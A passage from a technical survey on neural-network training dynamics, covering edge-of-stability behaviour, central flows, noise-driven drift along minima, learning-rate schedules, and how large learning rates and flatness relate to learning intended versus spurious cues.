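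Neural networks tend to reach this limit on their own. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate in the direction of highest curvature, and after about 215 steps the oscillations were large enough to make the loss jump. Training would have diverged on a quadratic loss. Here it entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the loss started falling again, with brief rises, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

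The large steps were holding the sharpness down. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new limit of 300. In a VGG image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Keeping it below the limit throughout would have required impractically small learning rates. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wider networks and on easier tasks, and its cause is still unknown.

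### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge. Let S be the sharpness, y the amount by which it exceeds 2/η, and x the displacement in the steepest direction. Two more quantities describe the surrounding landscape:

- a = −∇L·∇S, the rate at which ordinary downhill movement raises the sharpness;
- g = ‖∇S‖², which measures how quickly the sharpness changes with the weights.

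In a simplified model, one step gives

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x and y′ = y + η(a − ½gx²).

The cycle then has four stages:

1. While x is small, y rises by about ηa per step. This is progressive sharpening.
2. Once y is positive, x grows at every step while its sign alternates.
3. When x² exceeds 2a/g, the second equation changes direction and the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Once y is negative, x shrinks, and the cycle begins again.

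The third-derivative term ½gx² pushes toward lower curvature, and the same term causes the drift under label noise. At the edge of stability, overshooting keeps x² above zero without any noise, in place of the random perturbations that label noise provides.

After a change of variables, these equations become a standard predator-prey model, in which the sharpness and the oscillation rise and fall in turn. They circle the balance point x² = 2a/g without settling there. If x is very small when the sharpness crosses the limit, the oscillation takes longer to grow and the sharpness overshoots further.

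Damian and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method that lowers the loss while keeping S at or below 2/η. The proof requires that only one eigenvalue be near the limit. In practice, several often reach it, and the oscillations then interact in complicated ways.

### Predicting the average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the oscillation and described only the slower movement underneath. With one eigenvalue at the limit, their central flow is

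dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)], with σ² = 2a/g.

Here σ² is the average of x². It takes the value that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, with the push from the oscillation canceling progressive sharpening. If the sharpness is below 2/η, or would fall without this push, σ² is zero and only ordinary gradient flow remains. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix describing the oscillations in all the unstable directions replaces σ².

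The extra term removes only the part of the downhill movement that would raise the sharpness. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of the central flow and the region of weight space available to it. Two learning rates give the same path until the path for the larger one reaches its sharpness limit.

The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate in tests on several kinds of network. When a vision transformer was trained on part of CIFAR-10, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed training loss. Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow became less accurate at higher learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Errors were also more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

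The central flow holds the sharpness at the limit from the moment it arrives there, so it misses the first overshoot. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the center of the oscillation, its direction and its size x separately. The center follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, and the direction turns toward the steepest one. The size changes according to

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

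The oscillation therefore takes time to grow after the sharpness crosses the limit, and the model reproduces the overshoot and the shrinking swings that follow.

Marion tested Edge Flow on four architectures and two loss functions, each with a small subset of CIFAR-10. It closely followed the loss and sharpness of gradient descent. On a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent. The timing of Edge Flow's oscillations depended on how finely the simulation divided each step, and its sharpness settled above 2/η by a smaller margin than in real training. Both flows describe only full-batch training, and neither has a general proof.

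### What the limit leaves undecided

In the two-weight model, the imbalance u² − v² shrinks only while there is an error, so with clean labels it stops changing once the model fits. But a perfect fit is stable only if its sharpness, u² + v², is below 2/η, which is 4 at η = 0.5. Gradient descent started at (1.5, 0.68) converges close by, to a fit with a sharpness of about 2.7. When it starts at (2, 0.51), the nearest fits have a sharpness of about 4.25, above the limit, so the error grows for about 25 steps and the imbalance shrinks. The run then settles near (1.86, 0.54), with a sharpness of about 3.8. Label noise would have moved both runs to (1, 1).

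A higher learning rate leaves fewer stable fits. At η = 0.95, the only stable fits with positive weights lie between about (1.18, 0.85) and (0.85, 1.18). Above η = 1 there are none, because even the flattest fit has a sharpness of 2. In this model, a learning rate just below the point where training fails can therefore nearly determine the solution, while a moderate one only rules out the sharpest fits. A run that starts exactly on an unstable fit stays there because the gradient is zero, but a tiny rounding error is enough to start it moving.

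The limit can also affect which of two tied cues a model uses. In the earlier two-cue model with c = ½, the sharpness at a perfect fit is 4 − 2w, where w is the weaker cue's share of the prediction. At η = 0.6 the limit is about 3.33, so training can settle only if w is at least one third. If both weights start at 0.01, the model first learns the stronger cue, and then the error oscillates instead of vanishing. Each swing raises Q, as label noise did, until w reaches about one third after a few hundred steps. With small steps and clean labels, w would have stayed at about 0.5%.

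This movement stops once the solution is stable, so the stronger cue still supplies two thirds of the prediction. If the two cues are identical, every perfect fit has a sharpness of 4, and a learning rate above 0.5 would keep the error oscillating without changing how much each cue contributes.

### Large steps can favor the wrong features

Lower sharpness does not always mean a better solution, even in a model where flatness and sparsity are related. In a study of diagonal linear networks, Even and colleagues found that large steps help SGD recover sparse solutions but can make recovery harder for full-batch gradient descent.

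This happens because large steps shrink the product of the weights uⱼ and vⱼ that define each coefficient βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². If gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to βⱼ, one step multiplies uⱼvⱼ by 1 − 4η²gⱼ². As with minibatch noise, this acts like smaller initial weights and makes the implicit lasso penalty on feature j heavier. With full batches and nearly uncorrelated features, gⱼ is large mainly for features that the true solution uses, because their coefficients still have to grow. Large steps therefore penalize the correct features most.

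Under SGD, the error on a single example produces a slope for every feature present in that example. The squares of these slopes are similar for useful and useless features, so the penalty is more even across features and favors sparse solutions in general. In this model, a large learning rate can therefore have opposite effects on the solution with and without minibatch noise.

### Can noiseless training match SGD's accuracy?

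Full-batch training can reach the accuracy of SGD on a real task, but large steps alone have not been enough. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tested full-batch training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With no randomness in its training steps, the full-batch run reached 89.2% without data augmentation. SGD reached 84.3% with standard settings and 90.1% with tuned ones. The full-batch run took 3,000 steps and SGD took 117,000, though each full-batch step used the whole training set.

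The full-batch method included gradient clipping, which limits the size of a step, and an explicit regularizer that penalizes large gradients. On a fixed training set expanded tenfold with altered copies of the images, full-batch training reached 88.4% accuracy when it only ran for longer and 95.1% with clipping and the regularizer. SGD reached 95.2%. The best full-batch result, 95.7%, used fresh random alterations of the images during training, so it still involved randomness.

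Minibatch noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this task. But the regularizer resembles the penalty on gradient size that SGD applies implicitly, so the experiment replaced one effect of noise with an explicit penalty. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the two methods found the same function or used the same image features.

### Which examples gain at the edge

The limit on sharpness can change what a network learns before it has fitted the data. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used full-batch gradient descent with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness first reached 200, they split each run into two branches with identical weights. They left one branch at the edge with the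 same learning rate and halved the rate in the other. Halving it raised the limit to 400 and let that branch leave the edge.

The researchers followed four groups of 50 examples:

- *inliers*, which were close to the average image of their class;
- *boundary examples*, whose nearest neighbors were evenly mixed between cars and trucks;
- *input-outliers*, which they made by pushing typical images far away from the average of the other class;
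- *output-outliers*, which were typical images with the wrong label.

They compared the branches at equal values of learning rate times number of steps, so that the branch with the smaller learning rate would not be behind just because its steps were smaller. In the median over five seeds, the loss on both kinds of outlier fell faster in the branch that stayed at the edge, while the loss on inliers and boundary examples fell faster in the branch that left.

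The central flow may explain why. At the edge, the weights also move along −∇S, toward lower sharpness. A group benefits if this movement also lowers its own loss. Kwag and colleagues could predict this fairly well from how closely the group's gradient aligned with the steepest direction of the overall loss. Soon after training reached the edge, the squared cosine between the two was 0.68 for input-outliers and 0.47 for output-outliers, but only 0.09 for boundary examples and 0.02 for inliers.

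Two further experiments showed that alignment and a lasting gradient are both necessary. In the first, the researchers moved each input-outlier as far as before, but in its own random direction. The images were just as unusual, but their gradients no longer added up, and the advantage of staying at the edge largely disappeared.

The second experiment used cross-entropy instead of squared error. The input-outliers' gradients still pointed along the steepest direction, but they shrank as the network became confident about those images. Only the output-outliers then had the advantage, because their wrong labels kept their gradients large.

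Which groups gain also depends on the data and the network. On images of cats and dogs, the boundary examples were farthest from their class averages, and they gained most until the researchers pushed the input-outliers farther out. In a small ResNet, the wrongly labeled images gained most. On ImageNet32, a set of small photographs, input-outliers gained from staying at the edge when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group did better after leaving it. More classes create several steep directions, which weakens the link between any one group and the steepest direction. Training also reached the edge later in these runs, after the network had fitted many of the outliers.

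The branches in these experiments differed in how well they fitted parts of the training set, so the experiments do not show a choice between equally good solutions. They do suggest one way the learning rate could affect a choice between cues. If a group of similar, unusual examples depends on one cue, training at the edge could make the network learn that cue sooner. Kwag and colleagues found some signs of an effect on new data, where staying at the edge improved predictions on extreme outliers when outliers had been the favored group. That result comes from a single seed, and none of the experiments tested a choice between two tied cues.

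### The edge of stability for SGD

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually stops rising well before it reaches 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity reaches the limit instead. They call it batch sharpness:

E[∇L_batchᵀ H_batch ∇L_batch] / E‖∇L_batch‖²,

where H_batch is the Hessian of the loss on one batch. This measures how strongly a batch's own loss curves in the direction of the step that SGD takes on that batch. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for a range of batch sizes and learning rates, while smaller batches left the full-batch sharpness lower.

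SGD can also oscillate without being at this edge, because minibatch noise keeps the weights moving around the minimum even on a quadratic loss with a safe learning rate. Andreyev and Beneventano separated the two cases by suddenly raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. If noise alone causes the oscillation, it widens and soon steadies. If batch sharpness has already reached 2/η, the weights diverge and the loss spikes before training recovers in a flatter region.

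Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why noise lowers the full-batch sharpness by adding it to the self-stabilization equations. For the sharpness to stay constant on average, the average of x² must still be 2a/g, with or without noise. But noise now supplies part of this oscillation. If σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction, each step adds η²σᵤ² to x². The rest of the update must shrink x² by the same amount, which requires a sharpness below the usual limit:

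S ≈ 2/η − ηgσᵤ²/(4a).

The variance σᵤ² is proportional to 1/B, so the gap should double when the batch size halves. In a fully connected network with a limit of 200, the sharpness settled at about 208 with full batches, 207 with batches of 1,000 and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the sharpness fell from about 202 with full batches to 131 with batches of 50. The measured gap grew slightly faster than 1/B as batches shrank. Liao and colleagues mainly tested how the gap changes with batch size, because its predicted size depends heavily on a, which is hard to measure.

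Noise added to the weights can have a similar effect to batch noise. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, computed each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. Larger perturbations made the sharpness settle at a lower level, and averaging the gradient over more perturbations raised that level.

The formula for the gap describes networks that are still learning, and it assumes that ordinary descent keeps raising the sharpness, so that a is positive. At a perfect fit the loss gradient is zero, so a is also zero and the balance behind the formula no longer exists.

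## How long does the drift take compared with a real training run?

In the two-cue model, label noise can take from a few hundred steps to several million to reverse the early choice of cue, depending mainly on the learning rate and the batch size. A long image-classification run can be just long enough for this reversal. Language-model training usually uses Adam, which changes the calculation, and the evidence on whether drift matters there is mixed.

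### Each kind of noise has its own speed

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, worked out how quickly different kinds of noise move the weights along a set of perfect fits when η is small. The table gives the number of steps up to a constant factor, where σ² is the variance of the injected noise.

| Process | Steps | At η = 0.01, σ² = 0.1 |
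|---|---|---|
| Fitting the data | 1/η | 100 |
| Drift from dropout | 1/(ησ²) | 1,000 |
| Drift from label noise | 1/(η²σ²) | 100,000 |
| Drift from minibatch noise at a perfect fit | no movement on either of the two scales above | none |

Fitting takes about 1/η steps because each step moves the weights by η times the gradient. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero, and any further movement depends on how the noise enters the loss.

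Dropout changes the average loss. Suppose the prediction is a sum of two parts, p + q, and the noise multiplies each part by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance σ². The squared error then averages to

(p + q − y)² + σ²(p² + q²).

The second term differs between perfect fits, so its gradient moves the weights by about ησ² per step.

If the label noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², the squared error (f − y − ε)² averages to (f − y)² + σ². The added σ² is the same for every solution, so it has no gradient. The drift comes only from the jitter around the manifold. The variance of this jitter is proportional to ησ², and the step size adds a second factor of η, so the drift per step is proportional to η²σ².

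Drawing a random batch in effect multiplies each example's loss by a random factor with mean 1, so it also leaves the average loss unchanged. At a perfect fit, it causes no jitter either. Shalova and colleagues found that adding minibatch noise to label noise changes the speed of the drift but not its direction.

σ² means something different for each kind of noise. For label noise, it is the variance of the noise in the labels. For dropout that removes a unit with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, it is p/(1 − p), or about 0.11 when p = 0.1. The theorem assumes that σ² goes to zero, so the common choice p = 0.5, where σ² = 1, is well outside it. For minibatches, σ² is the variance of the random factors, which is about 390 for batches of 128 from 50,000 examples, yet the weights still do not move.

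A larger batch slows the drift from label noise but not the drift from dropout, because dropout's drift comes from the average loss. Drift is also fast when noise is added to the weights before computing the gradient. This noise penalizes the trace of the Hessian, as label noise does, but the drift takes only about 1/(ησ²) steps.

### The two-cue model on the schedule of an image classifier

When c = ½ in the two-cue model, the weight behind the weaker cue grows by a fraction of about 2η²σ²c(1 − c)/B per step while it is small. With σ² = 1 this is η²/(2B), so the weight grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every

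- 200 steps at η = 0.1 and B = 1;
- 25,600 steps at η = 0.1 and B = 128;
- 2.56 million steps at η = 0.01 and B = 128.

200 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 steps at a batch size of 128. That covers about three such periods at η = 0.1, but only 0.03 of one at η = 0.01. If the weaker cue supplies 0.5% of the prediction after early learning, its share after 78,000 steps is about 85% at η = 0.1 and still close to 0.5% at η = 0.01.

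These numbers are for a lot of label noise, since σ² = 1 is the variance of labels set to 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. With clean labels and a loss that stays at 0.001, minibatch noise is about as strong as label noise with σ² = 0.002, so the drift would take 500 times as long. Momentum at its usual setting of 0.9 makes the drift 100 times faster, if training remains stable.

For a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger batch also means fewer steps. The total drift is then proportional to (η/B)², so doubling the learning rate along with the batch size leaves the drift roughly unchanged.

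The weights can also drift while the network is still fitting the data. According to Ziyin and colleagues, when symmetry creates the tie and η/B is large, the weights come close to the noise equilibrium early and stay near it as learning continues. With a small η/B, they start moving toward it only once the loss has nearly reached a minimum.

### Lowering the learning rate stops the drift early

Most training runs lower the learning rate η as they go. The speed of fitting is proportional to η, but the speed of drift from label noise is proportional to η², so cutting η by a factor of ten makes fitting 10 times slower and the drift 100 times slower.

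A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly from its peak to zero. The average learning rate is half the peak, but the average of η² is only three eighths of its peak value. In the 78,000-step example, a cosine schedule starting at η = 0.1 reduces the weaker cue's final share from 85% to about 5%. The effect is this large because the share grows almost exponentially at first. Shalova and colleagues expect their limits to extend to some changing learning rates, but proved them only for constant ones.

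### Weight decay and normalization can speed it up

Gradient steps lengthen a weight vector θ that feeds into a normalization layer, and weight decay shrinks it by a fraction ηλ per step, where λ is the strength of the decay. The gradient is proportional to 1/‖θ‖, so the two effects balance when

‖θ‖⁴ ≈ ηG/(2λ),

where G is the average squared gradient at ‖θ‖ = 1. The direction of θ then changes as if the learning rate were η/‖θ‖², which equals √(2ηλ/G). Drift takes a number of steps proportional to one over the square of this effective learning rate, and therefore to 1/(ηλ).

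*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) proves, for a continuous-time model of SGD, that the weights settle into a stable random distribution after somewhat more than 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the movement ten times slower, instead of 100 times, once the length of θ has adjusted, which takes many steps.

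The weights settle only within the basin where they started, because leaving it takes exponentially long. The theorem also requires noise in every direction along the set of minima. Label noise at a perfect fit doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no component along that set. The requirement also fails when two cues are identical in every training example and enter a fully connected layer.

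In that last case, only weight decay shrinks the difference between the cues' weights. It removes a fraction ηλ of the difference per step, so at the settings above about 2% remains after 78,000 steps. This shrinkage is proportional to η rather than η², so learning-rate decay weakens it less. With a cosine schedule, about 14% would remain.

### Step counts for language models

Li, Wen and Lyu found that Adam, like SGD, takes about 1/η steps to reach the manifold and about 1/η² steps to move along it. But Adam divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, which are mostly noise near a minimum, so σ²/B cancels out of the speed of the drift.

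Adam moves each weight by about η per step, so drift should take on the order of (u/η)² steps to change a weight of size u substantially. For u = 0.02, this is about 4,400 steps at η = 0.0003 and 440,000 at η = 0.00003. These rough estimates could easily be off by a factor of ten.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, often lasts longer than the first of these numbers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 95,368 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million tokens, or roughly 1.4 million steps.

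Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model then learns from example answers, is much shorter. It took 1,679 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, fine-tuned a model on 47.6 billion tokens in batches of a million tokens, which still took fewer than 50,000 steps.

Fine-tuning also tends to use lower learning rates. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each. The best learning rate for training all the weights was near 0.00003. These runs lasted between 78 and 313 steps, which is more than a thousand times too short for the drift by the estimate above. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, worked best at a learning rate about 33 times higher. Drift could then be about a thousand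 times faster, which would be roughly enough for it to occur even in these short runs.

### Does noise have a lasting effect?

In single-pass training, where a network sees each example only once, minibatch noise seems to have little lasting effect. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared small and large batches on two image classifiers and on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. When training repeated a limited dataset, smaller batches eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps.

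The researchers then reduced the noise partway through training by raising GPT-2's batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 of 4,800 steps. The loss dropped quickly and then followed almost the same curve as in a run with large batches from the start, but shifted in time. If the noise had led the model to a different kind of solution, the two curves would probably have stayed apart.

They also compared the models' predicted probabilities. Soon after the noise fell, a model trained with small batches was about as far from a large-batch model as two large-batch models with different initial weights were from each other. Earlier noise therefore added little to the variation caused by initialization. But the comparison used inputs from the same source as the training data. If two cues always agree on those inputs, a model would make the same predictions using either one, so this test could not reveal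 a change in which cue it used. The networks were also still improving, whereas the theory of drift mostly describes training after the loss has leveled off.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied that later stage in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Their models learned to fill in missing words, a task on which even the best possible model makes errors, so minibatch noise never disappears. They proved that at a minimum with the best possible loss, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian, as it does for label noise with σ² = 1. SGD therefore drifts toward a lower Hessian trace over about B/η² steps, even if it never sees the same sentence twice.

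They tested this on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. After the loss leveled off, the Hessian trace kept falling, and accuracy on tasks that used the models' internal representations rose by 1.6 percentage points on one kind of text and 4.0 on another. They also trained a separate model with an added objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks. It reached the same pretraining loss as a normally trained model, 3.20, but its trace was 19.3 instead of 8.0 and its accuracy on a later task was 50.2% instead of 55.7%.

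Models at the lowest possible loss give the same probabilities for the missing words, so any differences between them lie in their internal representations. Those differences can still affect what a model learns after pretraining. The theorem covers plain SGD, but the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and batches of 4,096. They show that the trace and accuracy changed together, but not that noise caused either change.

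Liu and colleagues also analyzed a case in which flatness selects a useful feature. A small transformer fills in one missing bracket in a balanced sequence. It can count the opening and closing brackets, or combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. The flattest solution counts the brackets, and it transfers to unbalanced sequences with high probability. The proof describes the flattest solution but does not show that SGD would find it.

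Tests on ordinary text give less consistent results. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained at a constant learning rate ended in flatter regions of the loss and performed better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with learning-rate decay. This fits the idea that decay ends the drift early, but a high learning rate also limits sharpness directly, without any drift along a set of minima.

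*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss of a 1-billion-parameter model from 2.609 to 2.621 but gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that stronger weight decay moved the model toward equilibrium faster, but the experiment did not test this.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that during pretraining, sharpness stayed roughly constant while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. To test the effect of decay directly, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay that began at step 1,000. Sharpness was similar in both runs and fell slightly. The researchers suspect that 2,000 steps were too few to show an effect.

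O'Neill and colleagues looked for an effect of flatness within fine-tuning itself. Flatness changed with learning rate and batch size in the direction the theory predicts, but among models with the same validation loss, flatness did not reliably predict which would do better on the task. Their main runs lasted at most 625 steps, so the differences in flatness may have come from the early descent rather than from slow drift.

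## Do large learning rates and flatter solutions favor the intended cue?

Large learning rates often make networks rely more on the intended cue, provided the unintended cue gives the wrong answer on some training examples. If the two cues agree on every training example, networks tend to learn the simpler cue, whether or not it is the intended one. Low sharpness does not reliably indicate that a network has learned the intended cue.

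### Training with a few counterexamples

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data with a core cue that always predicted the label and a simpler spurious cue that usually did. In Colored MNIST, the core cue is a handwritten digit's shape and the spurious cue is its color, which matched the label in 97.5% of the training images. Color no longer predicted the label in the test images, so a network that used only color would be right about 10% of the time.

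They built other datasets in the same way. Each Double MNIST image shows two digits. The network has to name the left one, but the right one is brighter and agrees with it 97.5% of the time. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph of an object (the core cue) with a digit that agrees with it 90% of the time. In a synthetic parity task, the network has to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and a shorter string gives the same answer in 90% of the examples.

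The core cue was always the better predictor, so these experiments did not test an exact tie between cues. But most runs continued until training accuracy reached 100%, which a network can achieve by learning the shapes or by using color and memorizing the exceptions.

Larger learning rates generally led to higher test accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. Between the worst and best learning rates, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 68% to 92% on Colored MNIST and from 26% to 48% on MNIST-CIFAR. The accuracy of a larger ResNet-50 rose from 42% to 96% on Double MNIST. Fully connected networks improved from 55% to 86% on the parity task, where guessing gives 50%, but only from 73% to 76% on Colored MNIST and hardly at all on MNIST-CIFAR. These figures are averages over at least three seeds, and the tables don't include the spread among seeds, so it's unclear from them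 whether runs with the same learning rate sometimes relied on different cues.

The effect also appeared in photographs. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair color and gender are correlated. Its accuracy on the worst-classified group of images ranged from 41% to 48%, depending on the learning rate. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with large learning rates relied less on the background, according to a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction.

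Other changes to training worked almost as well. The table gives the best test accuracy a ResNet-18 reached when the researchers varied one setting at a time. L1 and L2 regularization penalize large weights, focal loss emphasizes badly predicted examples, and ASAM is a form of sharpness-aware minimization that adjusts for the size of each weight.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
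|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 regularization | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 regularization | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| L2 regularization with a large learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The worst settings in the first seven rows gave about 70%, 25% and 86% on the three datasets. Large learning rates were therefore not the only setting that raised accuracy, though they more consistently combined it with other benefits, such as networks that kept their accuracy after many units were removed. Finding the best value of any of these settings requires test images in which the cues disagree, and a developer who doesn't suspect a spurious cue may not have any.

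### How counterexamples change what a network learns

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates help by making the network confidently wrong on images where color is misleading. Networks learn the simpler cue, here color, early in training at any learning rate. A large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network soon makes very confident predictions from color, including on those images.

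Suppose there are two classes, and the network's score for the class that color indicates is m higher than its score for the other. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) on an image where color is right and log(1 + e^m) on a counterexample, where color is wrong. If 2.5% of the images are counterexamples, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and 95% at m = 5. A confident network therefore gets most of its training signal from the few counterexamples. With a small learning rate, the pressure to stop using color is weaker, and the network can keep using it while memorizing the counterexamples.

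In these experiments, test accuracy correlated closely with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training. The results for focal loss also fit the explanation that counterexamples caused the improvement, though the correlation doesn't prove it. Large learning rates can also make a network's features sparser, but sparsity is unlikely to be the cause, because some learning rates raised accuracy without increasing sparsity.

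In a test on CIFAR-10, a network got almost the full benefit of a large learning rate by training at that rate for only the first 1,000 steps, or two passes through the data. Drift from label noise usually takes much longer, so the large learning rate probably acts while the network is still fitting the data, before it reaches a set of perfect fits.

Counterexamples also matter in an earlier explanation, from Rosenfeld and Risteski's *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and looked for the images whose loss changed most at each step. These images often fell into paired groups that shared a striking feature but had different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. Treating sky as evidence for "plane" lowers the loss on one group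 and raises it on the other.

At first the network balances the two groups. Once training reaches the edge of stability, its reliance on sky starts to oscillate, and the loss rises on one group and then on the other. When the network relies too heavily on sky, the images of other objects have higher loss and therefore larger gradients, which push the network to use sky less. To test this, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed networks a plain block of sky color during training. The block's internal representation first grew and then slowly shrank as the oscillation continued. A similar network trained with very small steps did not oscillate, and its representations of such features kept growing.

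The researchers picked out the groups by eye, and their proof covers training only until the oscillation starts. They also point out that methods that reduce oscillation sometimes improve generalization. The features that oscillate are not always misleading. Wheels and headlights produce the same pattern because both cars and trucks have them, but they still help to recognize vehicles.

Neither explanation applies to an exact tie. If color matched the label in every training image, relying on color wouldn't cause a high loss on any of them. If every image with a blue sky showed a plane, no other group of images would discourage the network from using the sky. A large learning rate could still affect the choice by limiting sharpness, as in the two-cue model, but that limit doesn't depend on which cue is intended.

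### Which patterns the network learns first

The learning rate can also change the order in which a network learns different patterns. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, studied data with two kinds of pattern. A linear rule can fit the first, but the pattern is noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The second needs a nonlinear rule but hardly varies, so a network can memorize it from a few examples. Most examples contained both patterns, but some contained only one.

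With a small learning rate, a two-layer network quickly memorized the second pattern. Examples with both patterns then had little loss left, so the network had to learn the first pattern almost entirely from the few examples that contained only that one. With a large learning rate, noise kept changing which ReLU units were active, so the network could not memorize the second pattern. It learned the first pattern from every example that contained it, and learned the second after the learning rate fell. Li and colleagues proved that this order leads to a lower test error, although they modeled the noise as equally strong in all directions, unlike real minibatch noise.

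They then added a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10 images. About 64% of the training images showed an object and a patch, 20% only an object, and 16% only a patch. A network trained with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately, while one trained with a large rate didn't learn it until the rate was cut at the 30th pass through the data. At the small learning rate, accuracy on images without a patch was about 70%, compared with 83% for a network trained on the original dataset. Adding noise inside the network early in training also delayed learning of the patch, even at a small learning rate.

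In the images with both an object and a patch, the two cues predicted the label equally well. But the remaining images forced the network to learn both cues, so the experiment measured how well it learned each one rather than which one it chose.

The later results of Barsbey and colleagues also favor large learning rates, but they don't confirm this explanation. In the earlier theory, a large learning rate makes networks slower to learn the pattern that requires a more precise rule. In Colored MNIST, that would be the digit's shape, which is the intended cue. The networks did start with color, and the large learning rate helped by making them abandon it later. If the intended cue is harder to learn and no examples contradict the easier one, the delay could make the network less likely to ever learn the intended cue.

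### Is a flatter solution a better one?

If flatter solutions generalized better, a drift toward low sharpness would at least tend to improve a network. But Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing any predictions, as *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) explains. This rules out raw sharpness as a measure of quality, but another measure of flatness might still work.

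Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by disturbing each weight in proportion to its size. For small random disturbances, it is proportional to

Σⱼ wⱼ²Hⱼⱼ,

where wⱼ is a weight and Hⱼⱼ is the curvature along it. In the two-weight model this sum is 2u²v², which equals 2 at every perfect fit, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally flat.

In the two-cue model, the same sum is 4(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the cues' shares of the prediction. It is lowest when the cues contribute equally, however much they differ in strength. The ordinary trace is lowest when the model uses only the weaker cue. So two reasonable definitions of flatness favor different solutions, and neither depends on which cue is the core one.

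Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on several collections of trained models. It did not reliably identify the more accurate models among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. By one version of the measure, the flattest models tended to have the highest test error.

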